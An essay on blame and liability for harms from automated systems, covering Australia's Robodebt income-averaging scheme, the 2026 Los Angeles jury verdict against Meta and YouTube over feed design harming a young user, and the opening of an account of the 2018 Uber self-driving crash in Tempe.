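The planned savings depended on people not replying. In *Operation Myrtleford*, a 2026 investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the National Anti-Corruption Commission noted that Human Services could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. It had promised about 867,000 over three years, and its cost estimates assumed that it would average the income of everyone who failed to respond. Officials were using this averaging to raise the money, so they could hardly call it a side effect, even though they could truthfully say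 that they wanted only genuine overpayments back.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission. Justice Beach referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts. A suicide usually has several causes, and the test in the settlement he approved is whether a debt "materially contributed" to the death.

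### Five years of warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, objected before the scheme existed. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed a document stating that the proposal would need a change in the law. The version of the proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and indicated that no new law was needed.

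By January 2017, newspapers were reporting on many people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the main body representing welfare charities had written to the responsible minister to explain why averaging was inaccurate. A Human Services lawyer, Mark Gladman, told a colleague that the legal arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Social Services instead obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought averaging acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case.

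Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. Human Services did not appeal. It corrected the individual cases but kept raising debts by averaging. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so few other people could learn from them.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. According to The Canberra Times, an official named Allyson Essex testified that she told a deputy secretary about the advice and that he replied, "it's legal - it's really clear that it's legal". The government changed course only after recipients sued it in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told it in September 2019 that averages alone could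 not establish a debt. Human Services still kept this advice from Social Services for six weeks, according to Lawyers Weekly.

Most of the damage came from the delay, because about four-fifths of the reviews took place after the press had explained what was wrong. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission cites figures of about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterward.

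### Whether ignorance is an excuse

Many of the officials could plead that they did not know the scheme was unlawful. The usual reply is that they should have known. Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), argue that this reply succeeds far less often than we think.

Their argument is a regress. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for being ignorant. Nobody can choose their beliefs at will, so they are to blame for the ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier failure, such as not checking, for which they are also to blame. But if they didn't realize they ought to check, that failure was due to ignorance too, and the same question arises again. The regress ends only if at some point the person did something they knew to be wrong. Rosen adds that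 it is very hard to tell from the outside whether this happened, so we should rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

Two compliance officials at Human Services developed the idea behind Robodebt. In June 2014 their branch wrote that the law was no obstacle, citing a section that allows a form of averaging only in specific circumstances. Neither man was a lawyer, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that averaging was unlawful. They thought it was acceptable because the department had always done it. If it never occurred to them that they should consult a lawyer, Zimmerman and Rosen would not blame them, because they did not knowingly do wrong at any point. A whole department could escape blame in this way, and its staff would have a stronger excuse the less they thought about the law.

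George Sher rejects the argument's first step in *Who Knew?* (2009). He thinks people can be responsible for more than they are conscious of at the time. In one example, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a problem there, and forgets the dog. She never knowingly does anything wrong, but most people would still blame her. Sher argues that she is to blame because she had all the evidence she needed, ought to have seen what it meant, and failed to because of her own attitudes and habits of mind.

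Randolph Clarke defends a similar position in *Omissions* (2014), using the example of a man who promises to bring home milk and forgets. He is to blame if he was capable of remembering and if forgetting fell below a standard that others could reasonably expect of someone with his abilities.

Zimmerman and Rosen could reply that it is unfair to expect people to act on a reason they don't notice. This is a good defense of someone whose evidence gives no hint of a problem, but the officials' own department, Human Services, had found that averaging nearly always gave a different answer from a proper calculation. Sher's view seems right for people in that position, especially when their job is to decide what strangers owe. The sceptics are still right that carelessness usually deserves less blame than knowing wrongdoing.

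Clarke's reference to abilities makes his standard harder to apply. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found "profound ignorance of social security law" in the compliance branch, and witnesses described the wider division as a graveyard for failed careers. Perhaps some of the branch's staff could not have worked out the legal problem themselves. That would excuse them for not solving it, but not for failing to ask the department's lawyers, which required no expertise. Their lack of ability would also shift some blame to whoever gave the branch so much power over people on benefits.

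### Mistake, carelessness and wilful blindness

An honest mistake is a false belief that a reasonable person might have formed from the same evidence. Careless ignorance is a failure to learn what a reasonable person in that position would have learned. Someone is wilfully blind if they suspect the truth and avoid confirming it so they can still say they didn't know. Courts in England and the United States often treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. Even Zimmerman and Rosen can blame a wilfully blind person if that person knew it was wrong not to look.

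The compliance officials' reading of the law in June 2014 may have been an honest mistake. By late January 2015 both had seen the objections from Social Services, and they prepared a response that they later accepted did not sensibly address the legal advice, so their ignorance from then on looks careless.

Investigators disagree about Morrison's culpability. The Royal Commission found that he was told the law would have to change, saw a proposal a few weeks later indicating that it would not, and "chose not to inquire". In a sealed chapter, it raised the possibility that he had dishonestly avoided an obvious question, which would be close to wilful blindness. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this in March 2026. It noted that the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, that ministers had to rely on their departments' assurances about legislation, and that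 a minister who suspected a deception would have expected it to come out and hurt him. These are good reasons to doubt that he suspected anything, but they give less support to the Anti-Corruption Commission's further conclusion that he was not even careless, because he had signed the earlier warning himself.

The Royal Commission accepted that in 2015 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not know Human Services would go on using averaging. But it concluded that she "refrained from enquiring too closely" because Human Services was resistant and the minister wanted the proposal to proceed. That was either carelessness or wilful blindness, depending on how much she suspected.

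The unfinished Clayton Utz opinion is the closest thing in the record to wilful blindness by an institution. Social Services had paid a law firm for an answer and received it, but officials could maintain that the matter was unsettled as long as the opinion remained a draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that each department either finalize a draft opinion or record why it had not, with a three-month limit. This remedy is sensible because it makes someone take responsibility for leaving a legal question unresolved.

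Some of the conduct was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled Social Services in February 2015 by telling two of its officials that the scheme would not use averaging. The commission thought the most likely explanation was that a demanding superior had worn him down. It also found that in 2017 Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct.

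Neither finding led to a prosecution. The commission could make its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not hear key admissions made during the investigation. The commission cleared Morrison, the former Human Services secretary Kathryn Campbell, and two other officials of corrupt conduct, but agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration.

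In a separate inquiry that ended in 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. They included Campbell and Renée Leon, who succeeded her as secretary. Only people who still worked for the public service could be fined or demoted.

### Many hands

Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it can be difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum extended the point to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She noted that the people closest to a failure often did not make the decisions behind it, and that people can also blame the computer. The computer is a poor excuse for Robodebt because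 the error came from the averaging rule, which staff applied by hand during a pilot in 2015. Automation made false debts cheaper to raise and far more numerous.

Ministers and officials each relied on someone else to have checked that the scheme was lawful, but nobody had checked properly. Wilson relied on an assurance from Human Services that averaging had been dropped. Ministers in the Cabinet committee relied on the two departments to tell them whether the law had to change. In 2017 the Ombudsman relied on what Social Services told him, and reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the legislation. Ministers and both departments then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

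Thompson would judge each official's responsibility by what they contributed and by what they knew or should have known. He rejects the ideas that the person at the top should take all the blame and that only the organization as a whole can be blamed.

Dividing work among several people doesn't remove their blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be shared out. A court does divide damages this way. When the Anna C sank, there was one loss to divide, so each party that paid a third reduced what the others had to pay. But if two nurses each fail to check the same chart, one nurse's lapse doesn't halve the other's blame. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that competent independent legal advice in early 2015 would very likely have stopped Robodebt, at least until Parliament changed the law. Such advice would have cost very little compared with the expected harm, so not getting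 it was clearly negligent under the Hand formula. Several senior people could have asked for it, and each of them can be blamed for not doing so.

Still, divided work does excuse some people. A call center worker who saw only one file at a time had little chance of recognizing a general error. Others noticed problems but could not stop the scheme. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) mentions Tenille Collins, an assistant director who objected in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing, and other staff who felt silenced and left the public service. Their managers bear more responsibility, because a manager who discourages warnings can't use the lack of warnings as an excuse. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Withnell's superior frightened her subordinates so much that few would bring her bad news.

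Dividing the work in Robodebt put more people at fault, although many of them were less to blame than a single person who knew everything and went ahead would have been. The division might have left nobody to blame if the relevant knowledge had been so scattered that nobody had reason to ask questions, but the documents show that several people had reason to ask.

### Who paid, and what the courts left undecided

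Recipients began a class action in November 2019, claiming negligence and unjust enrichment. Under unjust enrichment, someone who has taken money without a legal right to it must return it, however careful they were. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the unjust enrichment claim. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totaling A$1.751 billion.

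The government settled the rest of the case on the day the trial was due to start, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a payment of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission later uncovered documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen, so two members of the class sought to appeal. In September 2025 Attorney-General Rowland announced a second settlement, for A$475 million in compensation, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. Justice Beach approved it on June 23, 2026. The government will also pay up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

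Most people who repaid a false debt can either accept A$1,750 without proving any loss or ask for an individual assessment. Awards for psychiatric illness are capped at A$50,000. People who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone close to them can claim if a debt materially contributed to the death. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that a company that financed the litigation is to receive A$35 million of the compensation and has gone to an appeals court over its payout.

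The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. Cabinet had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The public pays for both settlements, and none of the officials has to contribute.

Despite these sums, no court found that the government had been negligent. In *Amato*, a case brought by one recipient, the Federal Court declared in November 2019 that averaged income alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. That ruling concerned the department's legal powers, not whether anyone had been careless. The class action ended in a settlement, so no judge decided whether the government owed welfare recipients a duty of care. It was far from certain that it did, because courts are slower to recognize such a duty for financial loss and distress than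 for physical injury, especially when a public body is using statutory powers.

The second settlement added a claim for misfeasance in public office. A claimant must show that an official acted unlawfully, knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it, and knew harm was likely or was recklessly indifferent to the risk. Justice Beach thought this would not be easy to prove against individuals. If the recipients had succeeded, he thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the government liable for what its officials did. He had to decide only whether the settlement was a fair and reasonable compromise, so his remarks are not a finding of liability.

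Misfeasance does not cover officials who were merely careless. Justice Murphy, who approved the 2021 settlement, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing". Negligence covers people who should have known, but no court ruled on the negligence claim, so another agency that carelessly made the same mistake could still argue that it owed its clients no duty of care.

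## Social media feeds and a young user: the 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube

A social media feed is weakly agentic. It learns what keeps each user on the app and adjusts what it shows them, whereas Robodebt's formula treated everyone alike. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube had negligently harmed a young woman who had used both platforms since childhood.

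### How a feed can harm someone without measuring harm

A typical feed starts with a few hundred posts that it could show a user. For each one, a model trained on past behavior predicts how the user will react, and the system combines the predictions into a score. A simplified version is

score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(comment) + w₃·P(share) + w₄·E(seconds watched),

where P is a probability, E is an expected value, and the company chooses the weights w₁ to w₄. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Nothing in the formula represents how the user will feel tomorrow.

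Suppose a 13-year-old girl worries about her weight. She watches diet videos for 40 seconds on average and her friends' holiday clips for 10, so the diet videos rank higher. She may keep watching because they upset her, but the system records the same 40 seconds as it would for someone who enjoyed them, so it shows her more of them the next day. Most people mostly watch what they enjoy, so the company can honestly believe that it is giving users what they want. But ranking by watch time fails the minority who keep watching videos that are bad for them.

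A company could subtract a penalty for predicted harm from the score its feed uses to rank content, but it would first have to measure harm. Asking teenagers about their sleep or self-esteem is slower than counting the seconds they spend watching.

Ranking increases use. Guess and colleagues switched a random group of consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). Those users spent much less time on the platforms during the three-month experiment. Other features prolong use regardless of ranking. Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, autoplay starts the next video, and notifications bring people back.

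### What K.G.M. claimed and how the companies replied

The plaintiff, K.G.M., whom her lawyers called Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), though Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) says she joined Instagram at eleven. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check her "likes", and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

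Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore challenged the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The judge told the jurors to disregard the content she had seen, so they could consider that a feed never ended but not that it was full of diet videos. Ranking is hard to classify as design or content, because the company chooses the formula but much of the harm comes through other people's posts.

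The jury saw internal documents about Meta's interest in children. *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes slides that listed "time spent" as a main goal and called under-13s a "big bet for 2017", although Instagram's minimum age was 13. According to a 2018 presentation, people who joined Facebook at 11 were four times as likely to stay as those who joined at 20. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company later replaced time spent with "utility and value" as a goal, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

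A company can want to attract children without knowing that it harms them. Meta's internal research is more relevant to foreseeability, because in it the company acknowledged that some adolescents were more likely than others to develop mental health problems from unhealthy use. The research listed poor self-esteem, negative body image, social comparison and bullying as risks, and Kaley had experienced all of them. Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs* quotes a senior Meta researcher, Shayli Jimenez, who wrote that Instagram "is a drug". Her remark is decent evidence that staff saw a danger, but it does little to show that the company meant to hurt anyone.

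Meta argued that Kaley's life would have been much the same without Instagram. Her father had left when she was three, her sister had been hospitalized with an eating disorder, she often fought with her mother, and her records described emotional and physical abuse. She agreed that Instagram had sometimes been a "positive outlet". YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. According to its data, she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

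Both sides could use the evidence of Alison Pratt, a therapist who had treated Kaley since 2020. Pratt had never diagnosed Kaley with an addiction to social media but believed social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Meta could truthfully say that no therapist had identified social media as *the* cause. But the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, told the jurors they needed to find only that a company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and that other substantial factors would not excuse the company.

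### The verdict and the appeals

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours and found against both companies on March 25. It answered yes to all seven questions on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). The jury found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It also found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realize this. Finally, it found that Meta failed to warn adequately of the danger, that a reasonable platform would have done so, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in her harm.

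The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reported that jurors found both companies "knew" their designs were dangerous. But the verdict form asked whether Meta knew *or should have known*, so jurors would have given the same answer about a company that was careless but didn't know.

On a second form, the jury found by clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, without having to choose among the three. In California, despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety counts as malice even without a wish to injure, which makes the standard close to recklessness.

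The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, bringing Meta's total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million. The jurors voted 10–2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and 9–3 on the amount of compensation and how to divide it, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*.

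On June 9 Judge Kuhl refused a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her conclusion that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any of the content". Meta had argued that Kaley was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, since a feed without content would not be addictive. But a casino's customers are also drawn by the chance of winning, and the casino can still bear some responsibility for their addiction.

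Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported a week later that YouTube had appealed too. Both appeals are pending, so the courts could still change how they distinguish design from content. In the separate federal litigation, the Ninth Circuit appeals court said in August that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued.

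Thousands of similar cases are pending, and one verdict is a poor guide to how they will end. The next test plaintiff in Los Angeles dropped his claims against Meta. Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test* (2026) reports that a trial against Meta and Snap, which began in October, was only the second to involve individual plaintiffs. Other families have sued chatbot makers.

### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

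The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. State investigators had gone undercover to build a case that Meta's platforms exposed children to sexual predators, and the jury found that Meta had misled the public about safety. Meta said it would appeal. A company can be liable for deception even if its design was as safe as reasonably possible, so the verdict doesn't establish that Meta was negligent.

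Other states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it designed features that drove compulsive use, misled the public about the risks, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico was not among them. *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the settlement the day it was announced.

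Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Some later reports put the maximum at $18 billion. The guaranteed payments average $1.21 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

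The settlement conditions in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) apply to users under 18. They include a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, silence notifications at night and during school, and accept an independent auditor. It must also offer a feed that is not personalized, but teenagers still get the ranked feed unless they switch.

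If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition is sensible because a company that restrains itself alone may lose teenagers to its competitors. Under the Hand formula, a company's burden of taking a precaution is smaller when its competitors take it too.

Meta did not admit wrongdoing. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the agreement does not release claims by individuals or school districts, gives private parties no new right to sue over violations, and sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. If Kaley's verdict is upheld, it therefore remains the more useful precedent for an injured user.

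### What the research says about causation

The jury had to decide whether two apps harmed one woman, which it could do without knowing their effect on teenagers in general. Evidence about teenagers in general matters more for judging what the companies could have foreseen.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on quitting social media. Before the 2020 American election, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users were paid to deactivate their accounts, some for six weeks and a control group for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook for six weeks and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to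 about the 52nd percentile. In an exploratory analysis, women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect. However, the participants were adults, and they knew whether they had quit, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) avoided the second problem in *Social Media and Mental Health* by using Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and the effect was larger among students whose characteristics suggested they were susceptible to mental illness. The researchers attribute much of the effect to unfavorable comparisons with other students. That fits Kaley's account of her troubles, but Facebook had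 no ranked feed or infinite scroll at the time, so the study doesn't measure the effects of those features.

Christopher Ferguson was more skeptical in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (2024). He pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Critics replied that he had mixed breaks of a few days with breaks of several weeks, and that experiments with short breaks may mostly measure the effects of withdrawal. His estimate is about the same size as the others, so the disagreement is largely about whether an effect that small is real and whether it matters.

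Studies that follow children over time also conflict. The ABCD Study's *Raising Resilient Teens* (2026), which summarizes an American project with 11,880 participants, reports that participants with more screen time had slightly worse mental health, but notes that this is only a correlation. Using data from the same project, Nagata and colleagues (2025) found that when children used social media more than they usually did, they had slightly more depressive symptoms a year later, but having more symptoms than usual did not predict more use. Cheng and colleagues (2025), who followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester for three school years, found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms.

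Plaintiffs in the federal litigation allege that Meta buried evidence from its own research by halting its Project Mercury study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. As in other deactivation studies, participants' expectations could have affected what they reported in the pilot, but if Meta was worried about the method, it could have run a better study.

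Social media probably does a little harm on average, at least to young women, but the evidence for children is mixed. None of these studies isolates the features that the jury blamed, so the finding that those features harmed Kaley depends mainly on evidence about her.

### Knowing that someone will be harmed, but not who

Even a rare harm is nearly certain to happen to somebody if enough people are exposed. If each of n users independently has a probability p of serious harm, the chance that at least one of them suffers it is

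1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each user has a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious harm, a company with 1,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of seriously harming anyone, while a company with a million users has a 99.995 percent chance. The larger company knows it will harm someone, even though it treats each user exactly as the smaller one does.

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons examined this puzzle in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). The owner of a large construction project may know from experience that some workers will be badly hurt despite every reasonable precaution, and we don't normally blame him for going ahead. If he knew that lifting a certain beam would crush a certain worker, and had it lifted anyway, we would regard him as little better than a murderer. Simons defends this distinction, arguing that many small, justified risks do not add up to a grave wrong merely because there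 are enough of them to make an injury certain. Otherwise, a builder could become less culpable by splitting his firm into a hundred smaller ones.

Someone can be guilty of causing harm without knowing who the victim will be. A man who poisons one bottle in a thousand and puts them all on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will die, but he is guilty because nothing justifies the risk to any of the shoppers. When an actor knows that some people will be harmed but not which ones, blame therefore depends mostly on the reasons for taking the risk and on what the actor did to reduce it.

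Road builders and vaccine makers usually have good answers to both questions. Rotavirus vaccine causes a serious bowel obstruction in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 American infants, but it protects the same infants from a disease that used to hospitalize tens of thousands a year. Doctors warn parents about the obstruction and do not give the vaccine to babies who have already had one. An earlier version, RotaShield, carried a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000, and its maker withdrew it in 1999, within about a year of its launch. The United States also runs a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines, whether or not anyone was at fault. Road builders know that people will die on a new highway, but drivers know it too, and almost everyone benefits from roads. A builder who left out a cheap crash barrier on a sharp bend would lose this defense.

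Like a vaccine maker, Meta and YouTube can say that their apps benefit most users. Their position is weaker, though, because the jury found that users would not realize the danger and that the companies failed to warn them. A platform that sells advertising also earns more from a child who cannot stop scrolling, whereas a vaccine maker earns nothing extra from a child who has a bad reaction.

A platform can also learn a good deal about which users are at risk. A road builder will never know which driver is going to crash, but a platform has a record of the 13-year-old who watches diet videos at three in the morning. Meta's researchers had already described the kind of teenager most likely to be harmed. A company that could identify many of the users in trouble and doesn't look has chosen to know only that some users will be harmed, not which ones, as did the health service that never opened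 its list of silent patients.

This would not normally make the harm an intentional tort, because the Restatement requires a small class of potential victims, not millions of teenagers. It is relevant to recklessness, and the jury's finding of malice, oppression or fraud is better understood as a finding of recklessness than as a finding that anyone set out to make Kaley ill.

### Fragile victims and people who depend on you

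Meta's account of Kaley's childhood could count for or against it. If her family troubles would have made her equally ill without Instagram, Meta owes her nothing for the illness. If they made her more easily hurt by Instagram, the thin-skull rule makes Meta liable for all the harm Instagram caused her, even if a less vulnerable child would have been hurt less. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant does not pay for a condition the plaintiff already had, but pays in full for making it worse. If a feed turns a girl's mild depression into severe depression, the company owes her for the difference, even if her sister used the same app and was fine.

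This is difficult to apply to mental illness because nobody can observe how Kaley would have been without the apps. Jurors had to estimate that from her records and testimony, and the 9–3 vote on damages suggests they found it hard.

The English case Paris v Stepney Borough Council (1951) dealt with how much care fragile people are due. A garage worker who was already blind in one eye lost the other when a chip of metal flew into it. His employer knew about the bad eye, and the House of Lords held that the employer should have given him goggles even if it did not have to give them to everyone.

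In Haley v London Electricity Board (1965), workmen dug a trench in a London pavement and laid a long-handled tool across the approach to it. This was enough to warn anyone who could see, but a blind man missed it with his stick, fell and lost his hearing. The board did not know he would come that way, but the House of Lords held it liable because about one person in 500 was blind, blind people often walk alone in cities, and a suitable low fence would have been easy to provide. Haley is closer to the social media cases, since a platform also knows roughly how common a vulnerability is before it knows which users have it.

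The philosopher Robert Goodin offers a moral basis for such duties in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argues that special obligations come from dependence. If your interests are especially vulnerable to my choices, I have a special responsibility to protect them, and the more you depend on me, the stronger it is. People usually explain special obligations as ones that someone took on, for example by making a promise or accepting a job. Goodin thinks this explanation is wrong in many cases, since children have claims on parents who never planned to have them.

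One objection to Goodin's view is that people could impose duties on others merely by becoming dependent on them. A man who falls in love with a stranger and says he can't live without her does not acquire a claim to her company. However Goodin should answer this objection, Meta's position differs from the stranger's because Meta sought out children and was willing to spend money to recruit them. If the jury was right about the design, Meta also helped create the dependence.

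Under Goodin's principle, several people can share responsibility in proportion to what each can do. Meta could argue that a child depends far more on her parents, who can set rules at home and take the phone away. But parents can't see which videos the ranking system has learned to show or redesign the app. Only the company can do those things, so it is still responsible even if a parent was careless.

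Goodin also thinks we should reduce dependence that one side can exploit, not just ask the stronger side to behave well. For a feed, that would mean making it easy to leave or switch off the ranking.

### A small average and a badly hurt minority

A very small average effect can include serious harm to a small group. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed makes 2 percent of teenagers worse off by 0.8 standard deviations, a large change, and has no effect on the rest. If ten million teenagers used the feed, it would seriously harm 200,000 of them, but the average effect would be only 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 15.7/d² people in each group, or roughly 61,000 here. Both deactivation experiments were much smaller.

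A trivial effect on everyone could produce the same small average, so the average doesn't prove that such a minority exists. Valkenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem*, looked for one by questioning 387 Dutch teenagers several times a day for three weeks. Social media use had little or no effect on self-esteem for 88 percent of them, a positive effect for 4 percent and a negative effect for 8 percent. The negative effects were modest, and a dip in self-esteem lasting a few hours is not an illness, but the study shows that the average describes some teenagers badly.

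The Hand formula for negligence depends on total harm, so the average is the wrong figure to use. A total of 200,000 serious injuries is large even if 9.8 million other teenagers notice nothing. Courts deciding negligence are less likely to consider whether so many children should be using feeds at all, for the reasons Shavell gives about levels of activity.

Adding up harms and benefits could still go against the minority if enough other people enjoyed the feed enough. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) protects them better. He asks whether a principle can be justified to each person separately, so no number of slight annoyances can add up to outweigh one grave injury. A teenager who becomes seriously ill has a much stronger complaint against having no time limit than another teenager has against losing a third hour of scrolling. Taken too far, the argument would forbid roads,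 because some driver always ends up with the strongest complaint. It works best where a precaution imposes little burden and the people at risk can't protect themselves.

A platform therefore owes its users precautions at least equivalent to the fence in Haley. It should study its effects on the users most likely to be harmed, not only the average user, tell families what it finds, give minors the safer settings by default, and act when a particular child shows signs of trouble. It can do all this without closing the service to everyone else.

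But the vulnerable minority may not all need the same protection. Some isolated teenagers rely on social media for company, as Kaley sometimes did when she posted about her problems at home. Under the settlement with the states, only a parent can lift the time limit, which is reasonable for most children but does little to help a child who went online because of her parents.

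## The Tempe crash: blame when a person supervises the machine

A common safeguard for an automated system is a person who watches it and takes over when it fails. Uber used this safeguard when it tested self-driving cars on public roads. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The employee in the driver's seat was looking down.

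The car was weakly agentic. It steered, braked and changed lanes by itself, but only along routes that Uber had mapped in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, was traveling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. That was early enough to stop, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

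| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
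| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without that record it could not calculate that she was crossing the road, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software applied a general assumption that vehicles and bicycles travel along their lanes.

The software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have helped much, because Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movements, and only if it classified them as a pedestrian throughout. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of the block. Uber used motorized dummies to train operators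 to look out for such people.

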